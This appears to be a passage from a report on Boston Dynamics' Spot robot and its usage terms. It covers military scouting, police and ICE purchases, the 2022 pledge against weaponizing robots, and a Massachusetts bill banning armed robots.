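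The appeal to saving lives is weaker than it sounds. Armour protects a tank's crew, but that does not make the tank harmless. A soldier who survives the approach to a building can then attack the people inside, which is why the army wants the soldier to survive. In The Conversation, researchers who study public debates on autonomous weapons warn against letting developers and military advocates shape opinion with the promise of "saving lives" while the military uses of such robots remain uncertain. Freethink notes that drones were surveillance tools before armies armed them. That is a reason to watch what armies do next, but it does not show that scouting breaks the terms, since arming Spot would be a clear breach whether or not scouting is allowed.

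On balance, the exercise probably did not break the ban. The contract forbids particular uses of the robot, not taking part in a military operation, and the company's dealings with the police favour a narrow reading of "enable". The critics are right, though, that a real assault would be a much closer case. Video of an empty room helps nobody to shoot, but if Spot's video shows a defender behind the door and the squad throws in a grenade, Spot has helped to aim it. The operator cannot know what the video will show before the robot goes in, so a rule that permits scouting only when it does not help soldiers to kill is almost impossible to follow. Perry's test of whether the robot is "actively" harming people does not solve this problem, and Boston Dynamics would have to either allow battlefield scouting or forbid it altogether.

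## How the company has treated military, police and immigration customers since 2021

Boston Dynamics did not impose the ban on unarmed military use that it was considering in April 2021. In October 2022 it publicly committed to working with military agencies, and it has since repeated that it sells to many government customers. In its main statements, the company has not addressed the harder question of whether soldiers may send the robot ahead of them in an attack.

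### The ethical principles

Buyers must follow seven short ethical principles. Three are general remarks about curiosity, people working alongside robots, and trustworthiness. The other four concern weapons, privacy, governments and legislation.

Boston Dynamics promises that it will "not authorize nor partner with" anyone who wants to use its robots as weapons or "autonomous targeting systems". If someone uses its products for harm, it says it will take "appropriate measures to mitigate that misuse", but it does not specify them. It makes the same promise about uses that violate privacy and civil rights laws, which adds little where the law already allows the police to film or track people. The company acknowledges that "personal identification algorithms" raise ethical and legal questions, but does not rule out facial recognition.

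Boston Dynamics' statement on governments covers US federal, state and local governments "and their allies", which would include France. The company considers it part of its mission to serve government customers "tasked with preserving safety and security", as long as the work complies with its terms of use. It says those terms prohibit "weaponization, targeting and violation of privacy and civil rights laws".

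Whether Spot may be used for military scouting depends partly on what "targeting" means. A Spot that a soldier steers from a tablet is not an autonomous targeting system, even if its video shows the squad where to shoot. But the statement on governments leaves out "autonomous", and "targeting" alone could well cover a robot that finds an enemy position for a gunner. The list of prohibited uses in the terms of sale does not mention targeting, so an army would have to ask the company for a clear answer.

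The page of principles has no date. The principles existed by 6 October 2022, when the company mentioned them in a blog post, but they may be older. The wording on weapons has since changed. That day, Seitz, in *Boston Dynamics, which makes a robot dog you can put a gun*, quoted the company's promise on its website to "not sell to nor partner with" people who wanted to use the robots as weapons. By August 2026, the website had the current wording, "not authorize nor partner with".

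The old promise was about sales, so it applied most clearly when the company took an order. "Authorize" is vaguer but may also cover people who got a robot from a distributor or a previous owner. Boston Dynamics would presumably break either promise by knowingly selling a Spot to a buyer who planned to arm it.

Seitz also found a sentence on the website that prohibited any use of the robots "to harm or intimidate people or animals". The current principles do not include that sentence, though it may have come from a different page. The terms of sale still contain the ban.

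### The blog post and pledge of October 2022

In the blog post, Boston Dynamics said it was committed to partnering with first responders, police departments, fire brigades and "military or government agencies charged with keeping the public safe". It listed supported uses, including gas detection, inspection of unexploded ordnance and suspicious packages, search and rescue, exploration of confined spaces and checks on damaged buildings. It also recommended robots for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

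Armies do several of these jobs, but the list does not include looking for enemy soldiers. The phrase "charged with keeping the public safe" could limit the commitment to work such as bomb disposal and disaster relief, or it could describe what armies are for. The second reading seems more likely, because the company set no separate conditions for military customers. Perry also used the company's general argument, that robots keep people out of danger, to defend the French exercise.

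The post accompanied an open letter in which Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to explore technical features that would make weaponization harder. According to the full text published by Axios, the firms were worried about "makeshift efforts" by individuals to weaponize robots, and were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and enforce their laws.

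Boston Dynamics restricts how government customers may use its robots, at least on paper, but not every robot maker does. Ghost Robotics, which had shown a four-legged robot with a gun at a US Army conference in 2021, said it was "not going to dictate to our government customers" how to use its machines.

The pledge did not make clear what counts as enabling a weapon. In *Boston Dynamics Promises Not to Make a Robocop*, Gizmodo asked whether police would break the company's rules if Spot opened a door and officers then shot an innocent man inside, and whether using Spot to carry ammunition for an infantryman would break them. When asked whether its police work contradicted its commitments, the company referred Gizmodo to the blog post and did not comment directly on particular police uses.

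Gizmodo argued that refusing to work with the police and the military would prevent more harm than the pledge. That is probably true of the harm Spot might contribute to, but such a refusal would also keep the robot from bomb squads, which have the strongest case for using it.

### NATO and other military users

The NCI Agency (2022), which runs NATO's communications and information systems, announced on 5 October 2022, a day before the pledge, that it was testing Spot for "military missions in hard-to-reach or dangerous environments". Michael Street, who led the agency's work on data science and artificial intelligence, suggested that the robot could go in first during an evacuation or where conditions were too dangerous for staff, and send back information for commanders.

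The agency mainly wanted to make Spot less dependent on its operators, so its staff planned to program the robot to carry out repeatable tasks by itself. They were also exploring a link with a drone, which would extend the robot's radio range and give it a view of the ground ahead. The tests that year used hypothetical scenarios.

This is unarmed military use of the kind the blog post supports, and it is much easier to justify than scouting during an assault. But the technical work would be useful for both, since a Spot that can map a collapsed building without an operator can presumably map a defended one too.

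Armed forces have also become ordinary customers. Kelly names the Dutch Ministry of Defence among the organizations using Spot, and FedScoop found procurement documents showing that the US Department of Defense had acquired some of the robots (*ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*). Neither Kelly nor FedScoop says what either military uses them for.

### Police forces drop the robot and come back

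In the weeks around the French exercise, the New York Police Department faced public opposition to its Spot robot. Videos showed the robot entering a public housing project, and residents objected to its cost at a time of tight city budgets and to what they saw as another surveillance tool. The department cut short its $94,000 contract in 2021 under public pressure. In these accounts, Boston Dynamics did not accuse the police of breaking its terms.

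The department later reinstated the programme and bought two Spots, according to Boston Dynamics. By November 2025, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police units for armed standoffs and similar emergencies) in the United States and Canada were using the robot. Houston had three Spots. Brendan Schulman, the company's vice president for policy and government relations, told Kelly that police interest had surged over the previous two years.

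Some of this work goes beyond observation. In 2024 a man in Hyannis, Massachusetts, took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. The state police sent in Spot to corner him. John Ragosa, the trooper who operated the robot, said the suspect "was stunned, thinking 'What is this dog?'" The police then used tear gas and arrested him.

Cornering and stunning a suspect goes beyond the observation role that the same force described in 2019, though few people would object to the outcome. As at Saint-Cyr, the robot went in first and armed people followed. If Boston Dynamics considers this proper use, it would have little basis for forbidding soldiers to do the same.

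Boston Dynamics told Kelly that public safety customers must outline their planned uses of Spot before the company ships a unit. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, did not think that was enough. "You can't really rely on the goodwill of a particular company," she said, and called for state and ideally federal laws.

### The sale to US immigration enforcement

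The most disputed customer so far is US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. On 27 August 2026, ICE published a plan to spend between $1 million and $2 million on Spot robots. The agency was already under heavy criticism after several fatal shootings by its officers. The same week, it awarded a $16.7 million contract for gloves that deliver electric shocks.

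*ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that ICE wanted the robots for "inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment" in places that might be dangerous for its staff. ICE named Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia, as the place of performance, without explaining why. The plan was still only a forecast. *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push* (Caldwell, 2026) reports that a day later the agency also posted a market-research notice, with draft specifications, for four-legged robots in general.

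The order followed on 25 September. Wriston and Chapin (2026), in *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company*, found the contract record, which shows a $1,304,296 purchase for ICE's Office of Firearms and Tactical Programs. That office may train officers or keep equipment at Fort Benning, which would explain the location. ICE did not seek competing bids.

RADeCO, a Connecticut distributor, sold the robots, which are a customized version of Spot called Cerberus. RADeCO adds thermal and infrared cameras, longer-range radio equipment and software for detecting chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The software sends readings to a phone app that soldiers and police officers use to share maps and locations. Wriston and Chapin were unsure why a tactical office needed the full detection package, since other federal agencies do most of the work on radiological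 and nuclear material.

Spot also has more ordinary uses for ICE. The agency's investigators deal with smuggling tunnels and drug laboratories, and *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026) mentions tunnels at the Mexican border as an example of what the agency would search. Checking a tunnel for gas is close to the main uses Boston Dynamics describes for Spot.

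Critics worry about what else ICE might do with Spot. Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, told FedScoop that "a camera-equipped canine that can open doors" was the last thing the agency needed. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted ICE to explain exactly how the robots would work without violating people's rights. Privacy advocates also asked how long the agency would keep the recordings and whether it would use facial recognition. Boston Dynamics said the Spots guarding World Cup venues that summer had no facial recognition, but FedScoop reports no such assurance about ICE's use of Spot.

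Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, imagined agents using the robots to corral migrants they were chasing. He argued that only the operator's restraint would protect anyone at that moment, and that the value of the manufacturer's ban "collapses almost entirely". He is right about that moment, but the company could still end the software licence or refuse repairs afterwards. It is unclear whether it would take either step against a federal agency.

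Boston Dynamics answered the first reports with a statement that WHDH (2026) printed in full. The company said that it sold to many government agencies, gave almost the same list of uses as in 2022, and stressed that "any attempted weaponization" was strictly prohibited. However, ICE had not proposed to arm the robots, and the critics were mostly concerned with surveillance and intimidation. The company could have given a more relevant answer, since its terms of sale forbid intentional intimidation and its principles cover civil rights, but it did not spell this out. NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* reports that the company did not respond when asked what would happen if a customer broke its rules.

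ICE's contract is with the distributor, RADeCO. The robot at Saint-Cyr also came through a distributor. If ICE had bought directly from Boston Dynamics, it would probably have had to publish a policy on its use of Spot before the first robot arrived. Whether ICE has that duty now depends on its contract with RADeCO. The order ran until 24 November 2026, so the robots have presumably been delivered.

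Protests moved to the company's headquarters in Waltham. A campaign notice titled *Robodogs* called people to a rally there on 20 October 2026 and quoted Anne Fabiny of the De-ICE Action Network as saying the group would not stop until Boston Dynamics "terminates ICE's license". The contract gives the company little basis for ending the licence before any misuse occurs, because the licence ends automatically only after a listed misuse. The company could more easily refuse further orders.

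The campaign's petition, *Boston Dynamics, Pull the Plug*, puts the number of robots at four and asks Massachusetts to withdraw a $25 million tax credit from the company. That number is plausible because it implies a price of about $326,000 per robot, somewhat more than the state police paid for a Spot without this detection package.

The petition is less reliable on what the robots can do, warning that they can knock down doors and attack people with "toxic irritants". Spot's arm opens doors by the handle, and nothing in the reported order involves irritants. A dispenser for them would very likely count as a weapon under the terms of sale. The fear has some basis, though, because ICE had earlier bought a robot from Icor Technology that can deploy smoke bombs.

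### A law against armed robots

Boston Dynamics has asked for legislation against armed robots. Representative Lindsay Sabadosa and Senator Michael Moore first filed a bill in Massachusetts, the company's home state, in 2023, and Boston Dynamics said it was proud to have helped develop it. The ACLU of Massachusetts also backed the bill, although it and the company had disagreed in 2019 over whether a state law was needed. The Robot Report noted that Kelly Peterson, a compliance lawyer at Boston Dynamics, later testified for the bill at the State House.

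The sponsors filed the bill again in January 2025. As filed, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025) would make it a crime to make, sell, possess or operate a robot or drone fitted with a weapon. A first offence could bring up to five years in state prison. Using a robot to threaten, criminally harass or physically restrain someone would also be a crime.

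The bill would fill several gaps in the contract. It would apply to anyone who has the robot, including a second owner or a distributor's customer, and individuals harmed by a violation could sue. It defines a weapon as any device designed to threaten or to cause "death, incapacitation or physical injury", and names chemical irritants. This definition would probably cover the stun grenades that divided the company's staff.

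Police would need a warrant to send a robot anywhere an officer would need a warrant to enter, and would have to report each use to the state. They could still use an armed robot to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone's life is in immediate danger.

The bill would change almost nothing for military customers, because it exempts the Department of Defense, the Massachusetts National Guard and defence contractors working for the department. It is also narrower than the contract in that it applies only to robots carrying a weapon and does not mention using a robot to enable one, so an unarmed Spot that scouts for riflemen would be legal even without the exemption.

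ICE is part of the Department of Homeland Security, so the military exemption does not cover it. But a Massachusetts law would not apply to robots in Georgia or at the Mexican border, and states have limited power to prosecute federal officers for what they do on duty.

According to Plural Policy's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025), the House replaced Sabadosa's text with a new draft in October 2025, so details may have changed. The law firm Mintz (2026) reported that the House had passed the bill 155 to 1 and that it was before the Senate Committee on Ways and Means as of June 2026. The Massachusetts Legislature's website shows that Moore's Senate version was with the same committee on 30 June. The bill still needed a Senate vote and the governor's signature, and it will lapse unless it is enacted before the 2025–2026 legislature ends.

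EFF's Guariglia wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (30 November 2026) that lawmakers and residents across the United States were realizing that no laws protected them from armed police robots.
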